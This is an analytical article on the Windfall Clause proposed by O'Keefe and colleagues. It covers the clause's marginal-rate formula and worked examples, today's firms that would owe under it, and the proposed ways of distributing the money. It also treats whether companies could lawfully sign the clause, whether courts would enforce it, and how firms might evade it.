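O'Keefe and colleagues set out the clause in a short paper in December 2019, a month before the report. Under the clause, a firm commits in advance to donate a significant part of any profits it could not have earned without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". Donating here means, roughly, using the money to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to addressing harm from the AI that generated the profits.

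A judge would struggle to apply the breakthrough test, because it requires working out what the firm would have earned without its best AI. In the full report, O'Keefe and colleagues relied instead on a rough threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP). They found no company in history that had earned that much. The threshold applies wherever the money came from, so an oil company that signed the clause and earned enough would owe money too.

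The contract binds a firm, called the signatory, to pay money to a distributor, which has the right to demand it. A formula called the windfall function sets how much the firm owes at each level of profit. *The Windfall Clause* defines "firm" to include countries, universities and groups of researchers, but it deals mainly with private companies, which led the development of AI.

### What the formula has to achieve

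O’Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall function to have six properties:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily tell what a firm owes and whether it has paid.
- Scale-sensitivity: the sum depends on the size of the world economy when the firm has to pay.
- Adequacy: the sum is in proportion to the problems that motivate the clause, such as unemployment and inequality.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a firm pays small amounts as it approaches windfall profits, which gets it used to paying and gives the distributor practice.
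- Incentive alignment: a firm always ends up better off if it earns more.
- Competitiveness: signing does not leave a firm too weak to invest or to keep up with rivals that have not signed.

Bostrom's sketch lacks at least two of these. A firm would keep nothing above the ceiling, so once profits reached it, shareholders would have no financial reason to want more. The ceiling also stays at a trillion dollars while the economy grows. That was about 1.25% of GWP in 2014 and is about 0.8% in 2026, and it would be less than 0.02% if the world economy grew 50-fold, as in the basic income calculation. A company whose profits were the same share of world output as Apple's are now would then earn about $6.6 trillion a year and have to give away 85% of it, though it would be no more dominant than Apple is today.

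### The illustrative formula

The formula in the 2020 report is a "proof of concept" that its authors expected others to replace. Let *p* be a firm's yearly profits before income tax, as a percentage of that year's GWP, and let *W* be what the firm owes, also as a percentage of GWP. Then:

- *W* = 0 if *p* is at most 0.1
- *W* = 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1) if *p* is between 0.1 and 1
- *W* = 0.009 + 0.20 × (*p* − 1) if *p* is between 1 and 10
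- *W* = 1.809 + 0.50 × (*p* − 10) if *p* is above 10

The rates of 0%, 1%, 20% and 50% are marginal, so each applies only to the profits inside its own bracket, as with income tax. A firm that earns one dollar more than 1% of GWP owes 20 cents of that dollar, and what it owes on the rest does not change. In the interview for the Future of Life Institute, O'Keefe said his group had weighed several designs and chosen this one because people outside the contract could understand it.

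Under the marginal rates, a firm always gains by earning more, because it keeps 99, 80 or 50 cents of each extra dollar, depending on its bracket. If a firm instead owed nothing until its profits passed $1.2 trillion and then owed 10% of all of them, earning one dollar over the threshold would cost it $120 billion, and it would have to earn more than $1.33 trillion to make up the loss. It would therefore have a strong incentive to keep its reported profits below the threshold.

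O'Keefe and colleagues chose the 1% rate because a typical Fortune 500 company gives away about 1% of its pre-tax earnings. The 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate of 21%. They described a windfall firm's obligations as rising gradually to become "a second layer of taxation".

"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product (GWP). The firm would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, and 20% of the rest. That comes to 0.209% of GWP, or a little over 10% of its profits.

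The longer example uses dollars. A firm earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the world economy, according to an OECD forecast, produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 prices). It owes:

- nothing on the first $268 billion
- 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion
- 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion

The firm would owe a total of $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues pointed out that Americans gave less than that to charity in 2018. If the world has about 10 billion people in 2060, the total would be about $49 per person.

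The table applies the formula to the economy of 2026, with GWP of $120 trillion and 8.3 billion people.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Profits | Owed | Part of profits owed | Owed, per person alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5% | $600 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8% | $0.58 |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | 0.9% | $1.30 |
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | $251 billion | 10.5% | $30 |
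| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | 16.2% | $117 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | 18.1% | $262 |
| 20% | $24 trillion | $8.17 trillion | 34.0% | $984 |

A firm would owe almost all of the money on profits above 1% of gross world product (GWP). If its profits doubled from 1% to 2% of GWP, the sum owed would rise 23-fold.

### Where the formula is weak

The sums in the right-hand column are small for a scheme that might have to support people who can no longer earn a living. They would grow with the economy, and if GWP rose 50-fold, a firm with profits of 2% of GWP would owe about $1,500 per person. But the basic income of $40,000 a year in the vector field paper needed 5% of world output, and one firm would owe that much only if its profits reached about 16% of world output. O’Keefe and colleagues wrote that other efforts would also be needed, so the formula supplements taxes and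 welfare.

The total owed depends on how many firms share the profits as well as on how large the profits are. One firm with profits of 10% of GWP would owe 1.8% of GWP. If ten firms shared the same profits equally, each would be exactly at the 1% threshold, and together they would owe 0.09% of GWP, a twentieth as much. People who lost their jobs to AI would need help in either case. The formula would collect a lot only if the industry became as concentrated as the researchers feared.

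O'Keefe and colleagues thought a firm's profits were unlikely ever to jump quickly from below 0.1% of GWP to above 1%, so they expected a signatory to have years of practice with small payments. Nvidia's recent growth makes that less certain. The chip company earned about $4 billion before tax in the financial year that ended in January 2023 and about $141 billion three years later, a 34-fold rise. A similar rise from just under 0.1% of GWP would take a company past 3%. The researchers were also planning for a world in which growth might speed up enormously, which would shorten the practice period further.

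The Windfall Clause describes annual profits above 10% of gross world product (GWP) as hard to imagine. It argues that a firm with an unusually high profit margin of 20% would need at least half of all revenue in the world to earn that much. This overstates the difficulty, because total revenue worldwide is much larger than GWP. GWP counts only the value that each business adds, while revenue counts the same steel once when the mill sells it and again inside the car. Margins can also be far above 20%. Nvidia's pre-tax margin in its latest full financial year was about 65%, and a firm with that margin would reach the 50% bracket, which starts at 10% of GWP, with sales worth about 15% of GWP, though it would still be an extraordinary company.

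O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that people could dispute the true figure for GWP, but thought the contract could keep disputes rare by naming a body such as the World Bank. That would not settle which of the body's figures to use. World output in 2026 is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates but about $210 trillion at purchasing power parity. On a profit of $2 trillion, a firm would owe $170.8 billion at market rates but only $17.9 billion at purchasing power parity, because $2 trillion is then just below 1% of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues used market rates for 2018, but the OECD forecast in their 2060 example is at purchasing power parity. A single line in the contract would settle which to use, but the choice would change this firm's payment by over $150 billion a year.

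### One profit under both rules

Take a company that earns $2 trillion in 2026, about 1.7% of GWP.

Under Bostrom's 2014 rule, a firm with $2 trillion in profit would keep $1 trillion and give away the other $1 trillion. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, that would be about $120 each.

Under the 2020 formula, a firm with $2 trillion in profits would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, 1% of the next $1.08 trillion ($10.8 billion) and 20% of the remaining $800 billion ($160 billion). The total of $170.8 billion is 8.5% of its profits, or about $21 for each person in the world.

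So the earlier rule raises nearly six times as much. It requires more than the 2020 formula once profit exceeds roughly $1.01 trillion, and the difference grows with profit, because the company gives up all of each further dollar under the earlier rule and at most half under the 2020 formula. The 2020 formula raises more only by collecting small sums from companies below Bostrom's ceiling. Its lower rates would give a company a reason to go on earning and might make it more willing to sign.

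Neither sum would change the life of someone in a rich country. Divided among only the poorest tenth of humanity, the $170.8 billion would come to about $206 a person, over three months' income for someone living on $700 a year. The choice of recipients therefore matters more than some of the choices about brackets.

### Which companies would owe money now

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company whose 2018 profits exceeded 0.1% of GWP: Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, with $111 billion, or 0.129%. Apple came next with about $60 billion, or roughly 0.06%. These figures are after tax, although the report defines profits before tax. By that definition, Aramco earned roughly $210 billion, or about 0.25% of GWP, and Apple earned $73 billion, or 0.085%, which is still below the 0.1% threshold.

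The threshold has since risen from $86 billion to about $120 billion, and at least five companies have passed it. The table is based on their accounts for financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026, and on a world output of $120 trillion. Actual output in 2025 was a few percent lower, so the exact sums would be slightly higher.

| Company | Financial year | Profit before tax | Share of GWP | Would owe |
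|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2025 | roughly $190 billion | 0.16% | $700 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | 2025 | $159 billion | 0.13% | $390 million |
| Nvidia | to January 2026 | $141 billion | 0.12% | $210 million |
| Apple | to September 2025 | $133 billion | 0.11% | $130 million |
| Microsoft | to June 2025 | $124 billion | 0.10% | $40 million |

If all five had signed, they would together owe about $1.5 billion, or 18 cents per person worldwide. Almost half would come from oil. Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia are central to the AI industry, but Alphabet and Microsoft earn much of their money from advertising, office software and other older businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides build and sell AI, would owe nothing, because even their total revenue in 2025 was far below $120 billion.

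The pre-windfall bracket is meant to collect a small payment from today's largest firms. No firm is close to the windfall bracket, which starts at 1% of world output. In a later restatement of the proposal, the Future of Life Institute put the profits of the world's most profitable company several hundred billion dollars below that threshold. By the figures in the table, Aramco's profits are about $1 trillion below it.

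### What the promise is worth in advance

O'Keefe and colleagues also calculated what the promise would cost a firm on the day it signed. They imagined a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion profit by 2060, and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. They discounted future payments by 10% a year, since a dollar due in 41 years is worth much less than a dollar today. The payments were then worth $64.9 billion in 2019, and a 1% chance of owing them was worth $649 million. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate giver of cash in 2015, donated $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

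The calculation contains a small error. The researchers discounted at 10% by multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting, but the usual method is to divide by 1.1. The difference compounds over four decades. The usual method gives a cost of about $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's donations instead of 1.6 times.

That correction matters less than the guess about probability. A firm with a 10% chance would face a cost of almost $11 billion. The estimate also assumes that the firm owes nothing if it misses the $5 trillion and that a windfall, once won, lasts for ever. The researchers acknowledged that both assumptions are simplifications. The cost on signing affects whether directors may lawfully sign and whether they would want to.

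### Other ways to set the sum

O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that he would be "very surprised" if the illustrative formula turned out to be the right one. The simplest change would be to move the thresholds or rates, or to let the marginal rate rise continuously instead of jumping from 1% to 20% at the windfall line. A continuous rate would be harder for outsiders to check.

He favoured basing the sum on market value, the total price of a company's shares, instead of profits. Managers have a lot of control over reported profits. If a company earns $2 trillion and spends another $900 billion on research that accountants deduct at once, its profits drop to $1.1 trillion and it owes about $10 billion instead of $171 billion. Managers have much less reason to push down the share price, which would anger their shareholders. However, a company with a high market value and no profits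 would owe money it had not earned. The thresholds would also need rethinking, because a company that earns 1% of GWP would be worth 25% of GWP, about $30 trillion, if investors valued it at 25 times its yearly profits.

Payment in shares would ease the cash problem. If a company with 900 million shares issued another 100 million to a charity when it reached the threshold, the charity would own a tenth of the company and receive a tenth of all later dividends. Existing shareholders would pay through dilution, since each of their shares would earn a smaller part of the profits. A company could arrange this in advance by giving the charity contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a stated event happens, in this case the company earning windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested shares without votes, partly because handing over a controlling stake would raise further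 legal problems. The charity would then have no say in how the company used its AI.

Another variant would base each firm's promise on its prospects at signing. A firm with a better chance of a windfall could promise less, because each promised dollar costs it more in expectation. This is fair to the firms but has a drawback for everyone else. Suppose one firm has a 10% chance of a windfall, another has a 1% chance, and each is willing to bear an expected cost of $5 billion. The first would promise $50 billion and the second $500 billion. If one of them did get a windfall, it would be the first firm ten times out of eleven, and the world would receive the smaller sum.

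A firm could also cap the total each share can earn. Under a cap of 100 times the investment, somebody who bought a share for $10 would collect up to $1,000 in dividends, and the distributor would get everything after that. OpenAI adopted a cap of this kind for its first investors in 2019. A cap targets the few people who might become extremely rich, whereas the bracket formula treats a company the same whether it is owned by one billionaire or millions of pensioners. But once investors reached the cap, their shares could never pay them again.

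O'Keefe and colleagues left tax out of their windfall function because of its complexity, though such a function could take account of it. In the 50% bracket, a firm that also paid 21% tax on the same dollar would keep 29 cents of it, or 39.5 cents if it could deduct the donation from its taxable income. American law generally limits such deductions to 10% of a company's taxable income, so a firm in that bracket could deduct only part of what it gave. The researchers tentatively recommended that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should replace the obligation, but that a poorly planned national one should not. Since nobody could write that distinction into a contract decades ahead, they suggested that an independent international body could decide when the time came.

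### Who should receive the money

The researchers judged systems for spending a windfall by effectiveness, accountability, legitimacy and firm buy-in, and expected these to pull against each other.

Effectiveness could mean doing the most good per dollar or, more narrowly, repairing the damage that AI does. The two aims favour different recipients. A malaria programme in a poor country may save far more lives per dollar than anything else, but do nothing for a translator in Spain who has lost her livelihood to AI. O'Keefe and colleagues also left open whether a rule of equal shares would apply to countries or to people. If 195 countries divided the $170.8 billion equally, each would get about $876 million, or roughly $88,000 for every inhabitant of Tuvalu and 60 cents for every Indian.

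Accountability means that the people who control the money cannot use it for themselves or their friends. The researchers listed familiar safeguards, such as written reasons for major decisions, approval of each payment by at least two people, rewards for whistleblowers, outside review, and legal duties that a court can enforce.

The spending is legitimate only if everybody has some say in it, because the money is for everybody. The public might elect some of the decision-makers, international organisations might influence the spending, or individuals might have the right to sue over mismanagement. These options face the same difficulties as getting worldwide approval for anything. Each would also make the spending less effective, since voters in rich and middle-income countries have little reason to send all the money to the poorest ones.

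The clause needs buy-in from companies, which must want to sign it. To encourage them, the distributor could publicise their generosity or give them some influence over the spending. Giving them influence conflicts with accountability, since one purpose of the clause is to limit how far powerful actors decide where the windfall goes.

### The three sketched systems

In an appendix, O’Keefe and colleagues outlined three possible distributors and called each a "mere sketch".

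The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a committee of experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology. They would make grants to the projects that, according to the evidence, improved human welfare most cost-effectively, within the limits of human rights. With $170.8 billion a year, the committee would control nearly as much as the roughly $200 billion that rich governments spend on foreign aid, so most of the sketch is about preventing corruption and national bias. Its managers would come from and live in different countries. They would vote anonymously and could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own nation or the country where they lived. A cap on the money that any one country or grant could receive would limit the damage from a single bribe.

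Another idea in the sketch comes from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne. In the United States, usually only a state's attorney general can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund's charter could therefore give an outside party a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them.

The fund does best on effectiveness and worst on legitimacy. Most people in the world would get no visible benefit from it and have no vote. To win wider support, the researchers suggested guaranteeing every country a fixed yearly amount, perhaps in proportion to its population. That would leave the experts less money to send where it would do the most good.

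The Windfall Trust would pay people directly. In a trust, managers called trustees hold property for the benefit of others. Here the beneficiaries would be all living people, or perhaps all adults, in equal shares. The trustees could pay the money out or invest some of it for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold them to their legal duties. (An organisation founded later took the same name.) In the Future of Life Institute interview, O'Keefe said he had worked on the idea with Anthony Aguirre and Jared Brown of that institute. He thought one trust for eight billion people would be hard to manage and suggested one for every 100,000 people or so. That would mean about 80,000 trusts, each needing trustees, accounts and a reliable list of members.

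The trust is the closest of the three to Bostrom's equal division, and it is easy to explain. Its weakness is that each payment is small. If it costs $2 to get $21 to a farmer without a bank account, delivery uses up nearly a tenth of the money. O'Keefe and colleagues also had reservations about cash because GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities, rated some health programmes, such as malaria prevention and deworming, above cash grants. People who each receive $21 are also unlikely to pool it for research or other public goods. The researchers concluded that a basic income could be part of a distribution plan but should not be all of it.

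They thought companies might prefer the trust because it could offer to buy the firm or some of its assets, which would send part of the donated money back to investors. But investors would recover part of the donation only if the trust overpaid, at everyone else's expense. At a fair price, they would give up something worth as much as they received.

The AI for Good Fund would spend the windfall on using AI for humanitarian purposes. An oversight body would fund and monitor several "pods", each responsible for an area such as health, the environment or infrastructure, and could merge, split or close them. Governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives might share its seats. Pods would work towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. The researchers organised the pods by field because several of the goals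 overlap so much that a separate team for each would duplicate work. A pod could hire researchers, buy computing power, or pay people who had lost their jobs to do useful things that no market pays for.

This approach gets its legitimacy from goals that nearly every government has already accepted. But the deadline for those goals is 2030, thirty years before the windfall in the researchers' main example. The researchers expected the list to change as the world met its targets, and suggested drawing on other points of international agreement, such as human rights treaties.

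The fund would also have to buy AI, very possibly from the company that had just paid into it. So that the fund would not appear to be paying its donor, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed letting the company provide its services directly and subtract their value from what it owed, provided that a pod had asked for them. Their sketch has no rule for valuing those services. If a company charges customers $1 billion for a service that costs it $50 million to run, deducting the full price would let it settle $1 billion of its obligation for $50 million.

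### What nobody had designed

The researchers acknowledged that much work remained. The report contains no contract wording that a company could sign. It leaves accounting methods for later, including how to avoid penalizing sensible reinvestment without giving firms an easy way to shrink their profits. It also leaves open whether the money should go to countries or individuals, whether to favor the poor or the newly unemployed, and who would appoint the distributor's first managers.

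O'Keefe and colleagues expected to choose among the three systems, combine them or find another one after firms had agreed to the clause. They hoped that people would bargain more fairly while the stakes were low. But the distributor is the other party to the contract, so at least a provisional one would have to exist before any company could sign in the way they described. A company would also be promising billions to a body whose purposes were still under negotiation, and the people with the most to gain from the money would not yet know whether they would receive any.

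## Whether firms would sign a windfall clause and could be held to it

A windfall clause would distribute nothing unless a company signed it, and the directors, who would make that decision, work for the shareholders who would pay. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that signing would also benefit the company, because customers and the public would think better of it, researchers would be keener to work there, and governments would be less likely to tax or seize it. They thought these benefits could outweigh the cost, but called this "ultimately an empirical prediction".

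### What a company would get for its promise

The evidence that corporate generosity is profitable is mostly correlational. Some studies have found that companies with better records on social responsibility also perform better financially. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a virtuous cycle, in which a good reputation brings in money that funds more good works. But rich companies may give more because they can afford to, which would produce the correlation even if giving earned them nothing. David Vogel, a scholar whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, thinks social responsibility makes business sense only for some firms, mainly those that have built their brand on it and those that activists have targeted.

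A windfall clause is also an odd basis for a brand, because customers would know only that the company will give some money away if it becomes the most profitable in history. Newman's Own, by contrast, can tell people who buy its salad dressing that the profits go to charity now.

A reputation for social responsibility may also help firms recruit. One study found that firms with a strong reputation for it paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, and another found that executives in alcohol, gambling and tobacco earned about 30% more. Experiments have also linked corporate giving to greater effort by workers. Comparisons between firms can mislead, though, because firms with good reputations may also differ in industry, location or staff.

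Suppose an AI company pays 1,000 researchers $400,000 each, or $400 million a year. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a 1% chance of a windfall in 2060, the promise costs about $1.08 billion at signing. To cover that, the company would have to cut its pay bill permanently by about $108 million a year, or 27%. This is below 38%, but few companies could expect a promise about 2060 to lower pay that much. O'Keefe and colleagues cite staff protests at Google and Microsoft as evidence, but those protests were about military and immigration contracts, and they do not show that researchers would accept lower pay because of how distant profits will be shared.

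The argument that signing would lower a firm's political risk relies largely on writing about mines and oil fields, where companies pay for local projects to keep the consent of people who live nearby. O'Keefe and colleagues also describe Union Minière, a Belgian mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor refused because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The example shows that companies try to reduce political risk by offering money, but not that this works, and the independent Congo nationalized the company's operations two decades later.

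The critic Haydn Belfield, whose unpublished paper the researchers answer at several points, warned that politicians and journalists would read a company's signature as a claim that it expected to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that a signature is evidence of the opposite, because directors may lawfully sign only while a windfall is unlikely. This is logical, but it means that the companies most likely to earn a windfall, whose signatures would be worth most, are the least free to sign.

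### Whether directors may lawfully sign

More large American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, and Delaware judges rarely second-guess business decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake in the matter and rationally believe their decision serves the company. If courts punished directors whenever a gamble failed, directors would avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

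Donations must also be reasonable. Delaware courts use federal tax law as a "helpful guide" to what is reasonable, and that law lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its yearly taxable income. The only Delaware case on the point is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990). Shareholders of Occidental Petroleum objected to the oil company paying for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%. The judge approved a settlement that included the gift as "within the range of reasonableness" without choosing a figure, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision.

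This is a weak precedent, since the judge was deciding whether to approve a settlement and did not publish his opinion, but it does show how tolerant courts are of corporate giving. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's gift, though only a handful of gifts had been challenged.

The Windfall Clause report raises the concern that a triggered clause would take a company past the 10% guide. Under the report's formula, a company with profits of $5 trillion in 2060 would owe $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits. Payments pass 10% of profits only when profits exceed about 1.9% of gross world product, and pass 17%, the highest estimate in the Hammer case, at about 6.4%. A judge looking back at the payment might therefore still find it reasonable in many windfalls.

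*The Windfall Clause*'s main legal argument is that judges should assess the promise by what it was expected to cost when the directors made it, not by what it ends up costing. The paper compares the promise to stock options. In 2005, when Facebook was worth about $100 million, the company granted Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at 6 cents each. He used them to buy 120 million shares in 2012 and 2013, and gained over $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

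The comparison with options works for the timing of the valuation, but not for what the company gets in return. An option gives its holder a reason to make the company succeed, whereas a malaria charity that stands to gain from a windfall clause can do nothing to bring the windfall about. Directors would have to justify the promise by its benefits to reputation and recruitment, so the weak evidence for those benefits matters in court too. The business judgment rule helps directors because it protects a rational belief even if the belief is wrong.

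### How the cost grows as a windfall approaches

The $1.08 billion cost on signing is based on a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away. The table varies the wait and the probability but keeps the yearly payment at $488 billion and the discount rate at 10%.

| Chance of the windfall | 41 years away | 20 years away | 10 years away | 5 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.1 billion | $8 billion | $21 billion | $33 billion |
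| 10% | $11 billion | $80 billion | $207 billion | $333 billion |
| 50% | $54 billion | $399 billion | $1.0 trillion | $1.7 trillion |

A very profitable company could call the top left figure ordinary philanthropy, but not $333 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, and for this reason they describe the project as time-sensitive.

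A promise that costs little in dollars can still take a large share of a company's value. For example, a start-up might have no profits and owe its whole value to a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. By the same method, and ignoring tax, it would be worth about $11 billion, and the promise would cost it $1.08 billion, or 9.8% of its value. The percentage stays the same if the chance falls to one in a million, because the company's value falls too. The researchers claimed that extreme profits make up very little of a signatory's present value, but in an endnote they cited studies of venture capital, where a few huge successes supply much of the return. A start-up that makes losses also has no taxable income, so 10% of its taxable income is zero.

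A company can loosen the legal constraint by becoming a public benefit corporation. Delaware has offered this form since 2013, and O'Keefe and colleagues did not discuss it. The directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They could sign an expensive clause because it would help humanity, without having to argue that it would pay for itself.

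Public benefit corporation status permits generosity but doesn't require any particular amount of it. Directors still have to weigh the shareholders' interests, so they could be sued for giving away almost everything. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance profit against public benefit, and the public cannot. Shareholders can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation. A windfall clause would remain in force after such a vote, because the company would owe the money to somebody outside it. The status therefore makes signing a windfall clause easier, but it is a poor substitute for a contract.

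Many of the important companies are Chinese. O'Keefe and colleagues found Chinese law more favorable to corporate giving, though they stressed that none of them was an expert on it. Companies are required to "bear social responsibilities", although nobody can enforce this, and they can deduct gifts of up to 12% of profits. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, where the rules for directors look broadly similar to Delaware's.

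### Whether a court would enforce the promise

American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested giving the distributor duties in return for the money, such as publicizing the company's generosity, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. Even without such duties, many courts would enforce the clause under a rule that protects people who rely on a promise. A widely followed statement of the law makes promises to charities binding without proof that the charity relied on them. California and New York require some reliance, but setting up a distributor should be enough.

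A court can limit an award to what the recipient spent in reliance on the promise, so a distributor that had spent $50 million on offices and staff might recover that instead of the promised $488 billion. The researchers pointed out that courts often enforce the whole promise. In one old Californian case, the recipient had spent $1,505 and collected the full $2,000. Still, it would be safer to write the clause as an exchange than to rely on a judge to award the full amount.

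A shareholder who waited for the windfall before objecting would probably be too late. The time limit for such claims is normally three years from the signing, even if the shareholder knew nothing about it, and later payments under the contract do not restart it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the judge disagreed. Shareholders would therefore have to sue while a windfall was still remote and the promise cost little, when their case would be weakest. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, as the distributor would be.

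This legal analysis is careful, but it assumes that a company that might be richer than most governments would obey a judge. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that such a company could bribe or threaten officials or outspend its opponents. They suggested choosing courts in stable countries, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor shares in the company. They also suggested letting the distributor use any AI that might give the company an advantage in court. But the company would control that AI, so the distributor would have to rely on legal help controlled by its opponent.

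### Evasion and renegotiation

A signatory could try to book its profits in a sister company that had not signed, or move its headquarters and profits abroad, as some multinationals do to avoid tax. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed binding the parent company and counting the combined profits of all its subsidiaries worldwide. This would avoid a gap that US tax law had for years, when American companies owed no tax on many foreign profits until they brought them home. A signatory usually could not legally avoid the clause by paying the money to shareholders first, because dividends must come from what remains after a company's debts. Delaware makes a narrow exception for companies with recent profits but no surplus, and the researchers wanted the contract to bar signatories from using it.

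They were less convincing about the sale of assets. They argued that the price would count as profit, so the clause would take its share, and shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the business was worth to the seller. This assumes that the clause takes the same share of the price as of later profits, but their own formula does not. Suppose that in 2026 a signatory sells its AI division to a company that has not signed, at a gain of $1 trillion. That is less than 1% of gross world product, so the signatory would owe $8.8 billion. The buyer would owe nothing, even if it went on to earn windfall profits. If the signatory had kept the division, it might have owed about $98 billion, nearly 10% of the division's value. The contract would have to forbid such sales unless the buyer took on the promise. It could not easily stop the researchers who built the system from leaving to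 start a new company.

Renegotiation may be the simplest way for a firm to escape a windfall clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues did not treat it as a separate problem. The parties to a contract can usually agree to change it. If a company that owed $488 billion a year offered $50 billion a year and threatened ten years of litigation, the distributor's managers might accept, especially if people were dying for lack of the money. The public would then lose most of what the company had promised without anybody breaking the contract. A charter could forbid the distributor to settle for less, or let outsiders sue if it did, but the same rules would stop it from correcting an honest drafting mistake.

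### Seizure and taxation

O'Keefe and colleagues thought the clause might discourage a government from seizing the company, because its own people would share in the payments and other countries would resent losing theirs. The payments would give the home country little reason to hold back. If the company earned $5 trillion in 2060 and divided the $488 billion it owed under the clause equally among 10 billion people, the 370 million people in the United States would receive about $18 billion in total. A 21% tax on the same profits would raise over $1 trillion. Anger abroad might matter more, but a government that owned the world's most valuable technology could probably ignore it.

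The same figures make taxation look like the better tool. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted many of its advantages, since elected governments have more legitimacy than private charities and stronger powers to collect. They presented the clause as a complement to taxation and welcomed taxes that would achieve the same goals. In defense of the clause, they argued that a global tax was not politically feasible and that a company rich enough to owe a windfall tax could lobby against it. A national tax would also mostly benefit the country that collected it. The United States, for example, spent 1.2% of its federal budget on foreign aid in 2016.

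A commenter on *FHI Report*, O'Keefe's announcement of the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether a campaign for legislation might achieve more. O'Keefe preferred company policy because it requires persuading fewer people, is more flexible, earns the company more credit and is easier to make permanent. Flexibility and permanence seem to conflict, but companies could negotiate freely before signing and be bound afterwards. That would require a contract with few ways out.

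Another commenter, who used the name Larks, pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues told companies that signing would make heavy taxes less likely, but told everyone else that the clause was no substitute for tax. O'Keefe replied that both could be true, because a private contract can't stop a government from taxing but might make it less inclined to. The two claims are then consistent, but the clause could still reduce tax revenue. If goodwill towards a company that earned $5 trillion persuaded Congress to drop an extra 10% tax on its profits, the Treasury would lose $500 billion, slightly more than the clause would pay. The world's poor might still gain, but American workers who had lost their jobs would probably be worse off.

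Breaking up the company is another alternative, but American antitrust law does not punish a company for being a monopoly unless it gained or kept that position by anticompetitive conduct. The researchers feared a company that won because its AI was better and cheaper to copy, and such a company would be hard to prosecute.

### Lost investment and competition from non-signatories

Larks also argued that a tax on profits does growing harm over time, because companies invest less and everyone ends up poorer. The argument draws on a result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who found that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. A project that returns 20% before tax is attractive, but after a corporate tax of about 25% and a windfall payment of 50%, only 5% remains, which is probably less than investors could earn elsewhere.

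This example uses the top rate, which applies only to profits above 10% of gross world product. At the 20% rate, the project would return 11%, which some investors would accept. O'Keefe and colleagues had already answered the general objection by arguing that windfall profits are too unlikely to affect present decisions, and that the world might need a fairer distribution more than faster innovation. Larks called the second argument a non-sequitur, since being rich already doesn't make further growth less valuable. In the discussion, O'Keefe conceded that the report had not adequately answered the literature against taxing companies and that the clause would discourage some innovation, but he thought its benefits probably outweighed this.

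They also disagreed about whether the clause corrects for the harm that AI development might do to others. Larks objected that making a large profit harms nobody in itself, and that a tax should target the harm directly, as a carbon tax does. O'Keefe compared the clause to a fuel tax that pays for roads, which doesn't measure wear and tear but roughly tracks it. The comparison is weak for catastrophic risk, because a careless company that never earned a windfall would pay nothing, while a careful one that succeeded would pay the most.

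Investors might also prefer companies that had not signed. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion without the clause and $9 billion with it. To raise $1 billion, it must sell a 9.1% stake if it hasn't signed and a 10% stake if it has. The difference is small in one round, but an AI company may need a dozen rounds. O'Keefe and colleagues considered this a serious concern and suggested paying the distributor in shares, while giving new investors shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. They added that if the clause unavoidably created bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing.

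A commenter who had spent five years as an equity analyst did not understand this proposal and tested three interpretations of it. The first, paying in shares instead of cash, changes nothing, because a company can sell new shares to raise cash or use cash to buy shares back. The second, a prior claim, helps investors mainly when a company goes bankrupt, and a bankrupt company would owe no windfall. The third is to exempt all shares issued after signing. If a company signed with 80 shares and then issued 10 more, the top rate would fall from 50% to 44.4%. This would protect new investors, but a start-up could issue so many shares over the years that the clause covered only 1% of them, and then buy back that 1%.

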